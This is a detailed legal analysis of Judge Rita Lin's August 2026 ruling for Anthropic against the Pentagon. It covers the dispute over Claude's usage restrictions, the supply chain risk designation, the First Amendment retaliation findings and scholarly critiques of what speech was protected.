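# First Amendment retaliation in the August 2026 ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon

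## The contract dispute, the government's three actions and the lawsuit

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* is a federal lawsuit over the Trump administration's decision to blacklist Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, after the two sides disagreed over military uses of AI. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor without a trial. In her 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) (the August ruling), she found that the government had punished the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and the laws that govern federal agencies.

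The principal defendant is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration and the case papers call the Department of War. Anthropic sells AI and also argues about it in public. It publishes research on the social effects of large language models, the pattern-learning systems that generate text and can carry out tasks for a user, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns for AI safety. The whole case involves both roles, because Anthropic was a supplier negotiating a contract and a speaker in a public argument about what such contracts should allow.

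### Claude Gov and the two usage restrictions

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built only for national security customers working in classified settings. The Pentagon gets the models through partner companies, including the data contractor Palantir, which, according to Anthropic, uses Claude on classified networks.

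The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to follow a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker protections. Its monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is also less strict, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

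That policy kept two prohibitions throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute centers on these two usage restrictions. They are only contract terms, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

The restrictions caused no trouble for a long time. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

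The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language on these points from December 2025 into March 2026.

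The Pentagon objected that it must judge for itself what its AI tools can safely do and that a private company may not make that judgment for it, according to Judge Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She has never ruled on who is right about that, and she did not need to, because both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and hire a vendor that agrees to "all lawful uses". Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. The lawsuit concerns only what the government did beyond changing vendors.

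### Three actions and their legal effect

On 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump posted an order (the Presidential Directive) on Truth Social. It required every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once and declared that the government would never do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. The ban also covered agencies with no part in national security. In March, Judge Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

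A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X (the Hegseth Directive). He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred all contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military, effective immediately, from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott because it forced third parties to shun Anthropic. As written, the ban applied even to dealings unrelated to military work, so a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not also be a defense contractor. Anthropic itself had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

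No statute supports the boycott. At the summary judgment hearing in July, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, conceded that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement powers Congress gave him, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account for the legal publication Lawfare. The government argued that nobody should read the post literally, but Hegseth had still not withdrawn it when Judge Lin ruled.

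The formal designation (the Supply Chain Designation) followed in a letter dated 3 March, which Anthropic received the next day. It barred Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on Pentagon purchases for national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and weapons. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the department. This was legally the narrowest of the measures, and the government's lawyers agreed at a hearing in March that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. But the Pentagon went further in practice, and on 5 March its chief information officer told every component to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days.

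Judge Lin assessed the two directives and the designation together, as the "challenged actions". This helped Anthropic because the president's and the secretary's angry public statements then counted as evidence about the more measured paperwork that followed. According to Parloff, Harlow objected at the hearing that each official acted under separate powers and that the defendants were not a single actor. Judge Lin still understood the government to have conceded that she must view the actions as a whole.

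### What counts as a supply chain risk

The designation rested on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it as part of the 2011 defense authorization act, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), which is standard language for defense contracts, uses the same definition. In its first instructions under the law, in 2012, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

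The United States Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* sets out the powers that come with the label. The head of the agency may carry out a "covered procurement action", which in this case meant excluding a supplier from covered systems, and may limit what the government discloses about that action. The section does not let the secretary ban a company from other agencies or forbid defense contractors to deal with it on unrelated business.

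Congress also requires the secretary, before acting, to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify the relevant congressional committees. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. These steps replace the notice and hearing that a contractor facing a ban would ordinarily get. Judge Lin presumed that Congress omitted the usual procedures because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary and docket of the case.

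At about the same time, Hegseth made a second finding against Anthropic under another supply chain law, section 4713 of Title 41 (the Section 4713 designation). Challenges to findings under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Judge Lin had no authority over the Section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

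### What Anthropic had to prove

In a retaliation claim, a plaintiff alleges that officials harmed it because of its protected speech. Such retaliation can be unlawful even if the government could lawfully have taken the same action for another reason. Judge Lin took the test for retaliation from *Arizona Students' Association v. Arizona Board of Regents*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents bind her.

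Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in constitutionally protected activity. It then had to show that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity. Because the test is based on a hypothetical speaker of normal resolve, a plaintiff who keeps talking can still meet it. Finally, Anthropic had to show that the protected activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions, though it need not have been the only one.

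Once the plaintiff proves those elements, the burden moves to the government, which can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without any wish to retaliate (the same-decision defense). Judge Lin relied on *CarePartners v. Lashway*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit case, for the rule that officials must show they *would* have reached the same decision, not just that they *could* have.

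That distinction matters here because everyone agrees that the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude. To make out the defense, the government had to prove a much harder claim, that a company which refused the same contract terms but kept quiet about it would still have faced a government-wide ban, a boycott by defense contractors and a label meant for saboteurs.

Judge Lin decided the case on summary judgment, which means without a trial. A court may grant summary judgment only when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion. That side needs more than a "mere scintilla" of evidence, but the judge must read the evidence in the light most favorable to that side and draw justifiable inferences in its favor.

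Anthropic therefore had to do more than persuade Judge Lin that its argument was stronger. On its own three elements, it needed evidence strong enough to win outright if nobody contradicted it. The government would have had the burden of proving the same-decision defense at trial, but to get to trial it only had to produce evidence from which a reasonable factfinder could accept the defense. Judge Lin held that the undisputed facts ruled the defense out. In discussing the defense, however, she wrote that the government had not carried its burden, which is closer to how a judge explains a verdict after a trial. The fair test of her result is whether a reasonable factfinder could have decided the other way on the evidence, even if it did not persuade her.

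The evidence she could consider also varied by claim. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the administrative record, the file of documents that the government certifies as the basis for what it did. On the constitutional claims, she could also weigh sworn declarations and emails from outside that file. This matters a good deal for the retaliation claim because the file contained little. The government's whole rationale for the designation came from a four-page memorandum (the Michael Memo) that Emil Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the contract talks, wrote on 2 March, after both directives were public.

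### From complaint to judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, six days after the date on the designation letter. It named 18 federal agencies and offices and their heads as defendants, but not the president, so any court order would have to apply to the agencies carrying out his directive. The complaint had five counts, and Anthropic filed a request for emergency relief with it.

On 26 March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo until the final decision and requires a finding that the plaintiff is likely to win. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped the agencies from enforcing any of the challenged actions and set Anthropic's bond at $100. It did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or bar it from lawfully moving to other AI providers. Judge Lin delayed the order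 for seven days to let the government seek an emergency stay from the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed on 2 April but never asked for the stay. In late April the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the injunction remained in force for five months.

The government compiled and certified its administrative record, and both sides asked for summary judgment, Anthropic on 10 June and the government on 24 June. By the hearing on 30 July, they agreed that the case was ready for a final decision on the written record. According to Parloff, Judge Lin said at the start of the hearing that the record looked much as it had in March and that the government's position had, if anything, got worse. She issued the August ruling on the night of 27 August, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, pointing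 out that the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

Her decision on the five counts came out as follows.

| Claim | Who won | Defendants affected |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment retaliation (Count II) | Anthropic | All except four agencies that took no part |
| Due process (Count IV) | Anthropic | All except the same four |
| Administrative law challenge to the Hegseth Directive and the Supply Chain Designation (Count I) | Anthropic | Hegseth and the Pentagon |
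| Administrative law challenge to agencies' cut-off orders (Count V) | Split | Anthropic won against the Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency; it lost against nine others |
| Separation of powers (Count III) | The government | All |

The four agencies that won on every count were the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they had carried out the challenged actions. Five more agencies won on Count V: Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA. Each had taken steps against Claude, but the record did not show that those steps were final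 decisions, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires for court review. These five still lost on retaliation and due process.

Judge Lin held that the government violated due process by taking away Anthropic's eligibility for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond, and that no emergency justified doing so. On the administrative law claims, she held that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott and that the designation did not meet section 3252's definition, skipped the section's required steps and rested on arbitrary reasoning. Her First Amendment holding covers only retaliation for speech. She did not decide Anthropic's arguments that the government also discriminated against its viewpoint and retaliated against it for petitioning the government.

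Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim because of how it argued the claim. It contended that no statute or constitutional power allowed a president to order every agency to stop using one firm's products, but it cited the procurement statutes only in passing. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that a president exceeded his statutory authority is not, by itself, a constitutional claim. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever background authority the Constitution gives him.

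That loss makes the retaliation finding more important. The designation and the boycott would remain unlawful under the statutes even if a higher court rejected the First Amendment claim. But Judge Lin found the Presidential Directive unlawful only as retaliation and as a denial of due process, and her Count V rulings against the eight agencies other than the Pentagon depend on those two findings.

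## What speech the judge found protected

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused a contract term, explained the refusal to officials in private, criticized the Pentagon's position in public, and built Claude with limits on what it will do. Judge Lin found that the private explanations and the public criticism were protected speech. She did not hold that the First Amendment protects the refusal itself, and she did not rule on Claude's design.

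In the August ruling, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic engaged in protected speech "[b]y repeatedly informing DoW, privately and publicly, of its redlines" and of "the practical and moral reasons for those redlines". DoW is the Pentagon, and the redlines are the two usage restrictions. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the refusal itself was protected, because a supplier that tells a customer it will not cross a line is both refusing and speaking. Her analysis of the same-decision defense strongly suggests that it was not. She asked whether Anthropic's contracting position alone would have brought the same punishment, which would be no defense if the First Amendment protected that position too.

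### What Amodei said, and to whom

Most of the private speech was email. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael defending the two restrictions, largely on technical grounds. On 15 January he set out Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing the D[oW]'s expertise in conducting its operations". Anthropic also had a practical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

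In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, in which he argued about what any government may do with AI. He listed four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He supported arming democracies with AI but wanted "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He gave the example of a government recording every conversation in a public place. He thought this would probably be constitutional, and wrote that AI could now transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of many or most citizens. He said he would support new civil liberties laws, or maybe even a constitutional amendment.

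Judge Lin summarized the essay as a call for "bright red lines" and "guardrails" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This slightly simplifies Amodei's position. He drew bright red lines against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but he called autonomous weapons "harder lines to draw" because democracies can legitimately use them to defend themselves. He asked for caution and oversight with these weapons. He mainly feared that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

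On 12 February he discussed the same subjects in an interview with the New York Times. The news site Zeale quoted him asking whether the government would use technical workarounds to "make a mockery of the Fourth Amendment", which limits searches and seizures.

Twelve days later, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth in person and repeated the company's concerns about both uses. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

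Amodei answered publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He began by listing what Anthropic had done for national security, and he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He then gave his reasons for the two restrictions. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on that reliability.

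He also disclosed Hegseth's threats and called them "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request, but that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor.

That statement is the hardest item to classify, because one sentence is a refusal of the contract term and nearly all the rest is argument about surveillance law, the reliability of weapons and the Pentagon's conduct. Judge Lin treated it as part of a public debate that the Pentagon had also joined. Hegseth's January memorandum requiring "any lawful use" clauses had a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and the press quoted him saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

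### The government's argument that the case involved no speech

The government argued from the start that the dispute had nothing to do with expression. In March, its lawyers told the court that Trump and Hegseth had acted on concerns about Anthropic's future conduct that were "unrelated to Anthropic's speech", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. They added that nobody had "purported to restrict Anthropic's expressive activity". In the summary judgment briefs, they wrote that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue".

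Judge Lin took this to mean that speech with any connection to contract negotiations cannot be protected, and she rejected that position as unsupported. Her reading is broader than the words she quoted. The government could have meant only that officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal rather than to anything it said about the refusal. That narrower argument concerns the officials' motive, which she addressed separately when she asked whether they would have acted even without Anthropic's speech.

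The government's position was less clear at the July hearing. Its lawyer, James Harlow, said the case was "not simply" about public criticism, as Parloff paraphrased him. But he also listed Anthropic's taking the negotiations public among the reasons for distrusting it, and argued that the First Amendment allows officials to treat speech as evidence of a speaker's intent. This argument is more serious than the claim that no speech was involved. If a company announced a plan to sabotage its own software, the Pentagon could reasonably treat the announcement as evidence of intent. But Amodei had announced no such plan, and to make this argument the government has to accept that Anthropic's statements contributed to the decision. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that speaking to the press is a core protected activity and cannot turn a contractor into a supply chain risk.

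Judge Lin relied on three Supreme Court cases to explain why Anthropic's speech was protected. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq. The Marine's father sued, and a jury awarded him millions of dollars. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred the award because the signs mainly addressed public issues, such as the country's moral conduct and homosexuality in the military. A few signs may have been about the family, but they did not change the overall subject of the protest.

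Judge Lin cited *Snyder* for the principle that speech on public matters "occupies the highest rung of the hierarchy of First Amendment values". *Snyder* also gives some support to treating Amodei's statement as public speech, even though it dealt partly with his own company's contract. But the church in *Snyder* had no contract with the government, and the suit was a private claim for damages, so the case cannot settle what happens when a supplier speaks about its own negotiations.

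*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) is closer on that point. Illinois required government workers who declined to join a union to pay it fees for bargaining on their behalf. The Supreme Court struck down the fees, rejecting their defenders' argument that bargaining over pay and benefits was mostly a private workplace matter. It reasoned that the bargaining affected how the state spent large sums of public money and could also touch on controversial subjects. Judge Lin concluded that a party can negotiate with the government and speak about a matter of great public importance at the same time.

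*Janus* also supports Judge Lin's decision to include private speech, since unions make much of their argument to public employers at the bargaining table. The Supreme Court had protected private speech more directly in *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), holding that a teacher did not lose her First Amendment rights by complaining to her principal in private. Judge Lin did not cite *Givhan*, though it would have been stronger support for the word "privately" in her key sentence. *Janus* was about making people pay for speech they disagreed with, and did not involve officials punishing anyone for speaking.

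In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because it advocated gun rights. Vullo argued that she had targeted business practices and relationships, which are not expression. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense and let the lawsuit proceed. The government's actions against Anthropic also targeted business relationships. *Vullo* is therefore a good answer to the claim that nobody had restricted the company's speech, since an official can suppress speech without banning it by making it ruinous for business.

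*NRA v. Vullo* does not make a business decision a form of speech. The NRA's gun advocacy was also quite separate from its insurance deals, so a court could ask which of the two had provoked the regulator. Anthropic's speech was about the contract term it had refused, so it is much harder to tell whether the speech or the refusal provoked the Pentagon.

### Private contract quarrel or public concern

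The government also argued that even if Anthropic had spoken, the dispute was a private quarrel over a "single contract", and airing it in public did not make it a matter of public concern. This argument matters most under Pickering balancing, a test more lenient toward the government that applies when it acts as an employer or customer, because a speaker who was not addressing a matter of public concern loses at the first step. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply, but she answered the argument in case a higher court disagreed.

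Judge Lin first cited *Havekost v. U.S. Department of the Navy*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision about a worker at a Navy commissary, a grocery store for military families. The worker lost because her complaints were about the workplace, not a matter of public concern. Judge Lin used the decision only to show that courts have considered attempts "to reach the general public" relevant. Amodei had made such attempts in an essay, a newspaper interview and a published statement.

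The government was right that publicity alone is not enough to make speech protected. Otherwise, any supplier unhappy with its payment schedule could gain a constitutional claim by issuing a press release. The speech must also concern a subject of public importance, and on this point Judge Lin returned to *Janus*. In that case, the Supreme Court said that state spending on employee benefits is obviously a matter of great public concern, even though the state and the union settle it in contract talks.

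*Janus* also contains the best support for the government's phrase "single contract". The Supreme Court contrasted one employee's complaint about not getting a 5 percent raise, which is probably a private matter, with a union's demand for the same raise for many thousands of employees. By that reasoning, the government could compare Anthropic, as one vendor unhappy with one clause, to the lone employee.

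Judge Lin answered that Anthropic "was discussing the appropriate limits on the government's use of frontier AI technology". She did not explain why the comparison with a lone employee fails, but the facts give a good reason. Hegseth's clause applied across the Pentagon's AI contracts, so Anthropic was objecting to a department-wide policy. Its two objections were also about how the government may watch its citizens and when a machine may kill someone. These are hard to describe as private matters, and this is one of the most secure parts of the ruling.

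### Whether refusing is a form of speech

Some critics think the free speech claim has a more basic problem. Michael Dorf, a constitutional law professor at Cornell, described it about two days after Anthropic sued, in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* He imagined a company called Humane Traps that sells animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that the agency uses them only to relocate wildlife. The agency then demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose. The company suspects the agency wants to kill wolves and coyotes to benefit ranchers, so it refuses, and the government penalizes it.

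Dorf thought the government would clearly have retaliated in that case, but against conduct rather than speech. People who refuse on principle to take part in something usually have views about it and often express them, but he wrote that "the refusal itself is not speech". He pointed out that the retailer Hobby Lobby and the Little Sisters of the Poor relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute, not the Free Speech Clause, when they objected to providing insurance that covered contraception.

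*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which Dorf did not mention, supports his view. In that case, law schools had restricted military recruiters on campus to protest the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court held that the restrictions were not inherently expressive, because an observer would not understand them as a protest unless the schools explained them. Similarly, when a vendor refuses to sign a contract over a clause, outsiders cannot tell whether it objected because of conscience, legal advice or price unless the vendor tells them.

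One of Dorf's two exceptions was for compelled expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a website designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Dorf thought Anthropic might make a similar claim, because large language models are "in a sense built out of expression" in a way that animal traps are not. He noted that the complaint did not make this claim, and he took no position on whether it would succeed.

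Dorf's other exception was for evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for speech other than the refusal. He thought Trump's and Hegseth's posts were such evidence because they attacked the company's politics and rhetoric. Judge Lin decided the case on this ground, so Dorf's objection is no reason to reject her ruling. It does show why the refusal has to be separated from the speech around it. If officials acted only because of the refusal, protecting everything Amodei said would not help Anthropic.

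Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, was less careful about that distinction in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's claim depends on the government having punished it for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its view of how the Pentagon should use Claude. That phrase combines speech with refusing to sign a contract, which is what sticking to a view means in a contract negotiation.

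Writing in April about Judge Lin's preliminary injunction, he identified two points that had helped Anthropic most. The company had gone to the press with its disagreement on an important subject of public debate, and the president and the secretary had themselves tied the punishment to its rhetoric. Both points concern what Anthropic said in public, so he and Dorf largely agree on the strength of the claim.

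### Claude's safeguards as expression

Several civil liberties groups wanted the court to go further and protect the design of Claude. They argued for this in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), a friend-of-the-court brief filed in June. The signatories included FIRE, a free speech organization; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group; and the libertarian Cato Institute.

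The groups described Anthropic's decisions about how to make Claude, and the usage policy that reinforces them, as expressive choices that reflect the values of the people who made them. Anthropic's developers choose the training data and train Claude to check its own answers against a written set of principles, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. As a result, Claude firmly refuses some requests. For example, it refuses to produce child exploitation material under any circumstances.

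The groups then relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show and how to arrange them. They compared Anthropic's developers to editors. They argued that the Pentagon was compelling the company to speak when it demanded that Anthropic remove its safeguards, much as if it had told a newspaper what to print. They presented this as a First Amendment violation separate from the retaliation.

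If the argument is right, it answers Dorf, because refusing to change Claude would be refusing to say something different, which the First Amendment protects. In its summary, the Cato Institute says the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change its algorithm, and EFF describes the government as trying to force a company to rewrite its code.

The facts of this case fit that description badly. The two usage restrictions are only contract terms, so dropping them would have changed what the Pentagon had promised, but not necessarily the model. According to Parloff, Harlow told her that the Pentagon had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. The groups have a better case if accepting "all lawful uses" would also have required Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Amodei did say publicly that the Pentagon wanted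 "safeguards" removed, but he used that word for the two contractual restrictions.

*Moody* also leaves it unclear whether an AI's answers are its developer's speech. The majority discussed feeds that apply a company's own content rules, and it expressly declined to address algorithms that respond only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. Claude writes a new answer to each request, and nobody at Anthropic sees what the Pentagon asks it. A court could find the training expressive and still doubt that every resulting answer is Anthropic's speech.

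Judge Lin's finding of protected activity covers only what Amodei and Anthropic told officials and the public, which would be speech whatever product the company sold. The ruling therefore gives AI companies no precedent for claiming that the government violates their free speech rights whenever it asks for a model with fewer limits.

The judge left two First Amendment theories undecided in a footnote, and they could still matter on appeal. One was content and viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treated Anthropic worse because of the subject of its speech or the opinion it expressed. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such discrimination, which would require the government to show that its measures were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

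The other theory was retaliation under the Petition Clause, which protects the right to ask the government to remedy a grievance. Amodei's emails to Michael and his meeting with Hegseth might fit that clause better than his essay does, because in both he asked officials to change their position. Anthropic might still have to argue that they involved a matter of public concern. In *Borough of Duryea v. Guarnieri* (2011), the Supreme Court held that government employees who sue under the Petition Clause must also show that they petitioned on a matter of public concern, and the government could ask for the same rule for contractors. If an appeals court reversed the retaliation finding, Anthropic could ask for a decision on both theories.

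## What the president and the defense secretary said in public

Anthropic had to prove that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did to it. Officials who punish someone for speech rarely admit it, so plaintiffs usually infer the motive from timing or from weak official explanations. But Trump and Hegseth gave their reasons in the same posts they used to impose the punishment on 27 February. Judge Lin reproduced both posts in full in the August ruling and relied heavily on their wording.

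Trump's wording matters most for the Presidential Directive because the judge had little other evidence of his reasons. At the July hearing, she said she saw nothing in the record as of 27 February about whether Anthropic posed a threat, and she asked how she could know what Trump had seen. Harlow told her to evaluate the directive on the face of the post, according to Parloff.

### Attacks on politics and objections to contract terms

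Both men mixed insults about Anthropic's politics, character and way of speaking with objections to its contract terms.

| | Politics, character and rhetoric | Contract terms and military authority |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY"; "Leftwing nut jobs"; "out-of-control" | "DICTATE HOW OUR GREAT MILITARY FIGHTS"; "Terms of Service" |
| Hegseth | "arrogance and betrayal"; "sanctimonious rhetoric"; "corporate virtue-signaling"; "Silicon Valley ideology" | "how not to do business"; "full, unrestricted access"; "Terms of Service"; "veto power" |

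Trump attacked what he took to be Anthropic's politics and did not mention the press, Amodei's essay or anything else the company had said. Punishing a contractor for its politics can also violate the First Amendment. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars a city from taking work away from a contractor, in that case a towing company, because its owner would not support the mayor's campaign. But Judge Lin decided a claim of retaliation for speech, and an insult about politics is only indirect evidence of anger at something the company said.

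Hegseth's post is better evidence for Anthropic because he objected to "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and rhetoric is speech. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI. Hegseth also used the term "virtue-signaling", which means publicly expressing moral views to win approval.

Hegseth also objected to Anthropic's contract restrictions. He accused the company of "duplicity", wrote that it had "cloaked" its conduct in this rhetoric, and said its "true objective" was a veto over military operations. On his account, the moral talk disguised an attempt to gain power through the restrictions. He could have believed that and still wanted to punish the talk, and the post as a whole expresses anger about both.

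The word "arrogance" is just as ambiguous, and Judge Lin explained it in two ways. In the March injunction ruling, she wrote that the government had punished Anthropic for "arrogance" in "being unwilling to compromise" its beliefs, which seems to refer more to the refusal than to the speech. In August, she wrote of its "arrogance" in "criticizing the government". Hegseth did not say which he meant. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and called its behavior "a textbook case of how not to do business" with the government, joining the two charges with "as well as". That wording is slight evidence that he meant the arrogance was something more than the business conduct.

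The D.C. Circuit later read that sentence differently when it upheld the Section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, reproduced the opinion's free speech passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority of two, acknowledged the "pungent statements" about rhetoric and ideology but concluded that, "for all its flourishes", Hegseth's post "squarely addresses" the refusal to accept "all lawful uses". He quoted the half of the sentence about how not to do business, with "to do business" in italics, whereas Judge Lin had quoted only the half about arrogance in her analysis of motive.

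### The dispute over "strong-arm"

Both Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. They may have meant that it used publicity to pressure the department, which is protected speech, or that it refused to give up its contract terms, which Judge Lin did not hold to be protected.

She concluded that the officials were using the word to complain about public pressure, because they had surrounded it with references to rhetoric and ideology and she saw nothing coercive in the private talks. Those talks had been "staid and respectful", and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if they could not agree. In March she had written more cautiously that the word "appears to be" about public pressure, but in August she wrote that it "is best read" that way.

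Trump's post gives Judge Lin's reading little support. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon and make it obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Judge Lin quoted this sentence in her analysis of motive but left out the second half, which is about contract terms. Trump may have meant that Anthropic used public pressure to force its terms on the Pentagon, but he did not mention any.

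Hegseth's post fits Judge Lin's reading better, because he called Anthropic's alleged attempt to strong-arm the military "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling". A company can signal virtue to few people, if any, in a confidential contract negotiation. But Judge Lin overstated the link when she wrote that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of strong-arming the military *through* its virtue-signaling and its "Silicon Valley ideology". In the post, Hegseth called the strong-arming itself virtue-signaling, and accused Anthropic of putting the ideology ahead of American lives.

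Hegseth complained about a "veto" in private before he did so in his post. At the meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his statement, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives during a discussion of contract terms that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" it. The remark shows that one of the main charges in his post began as an objection to the restrictions themselves. It does not prove that publicity had no effect on him, because the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

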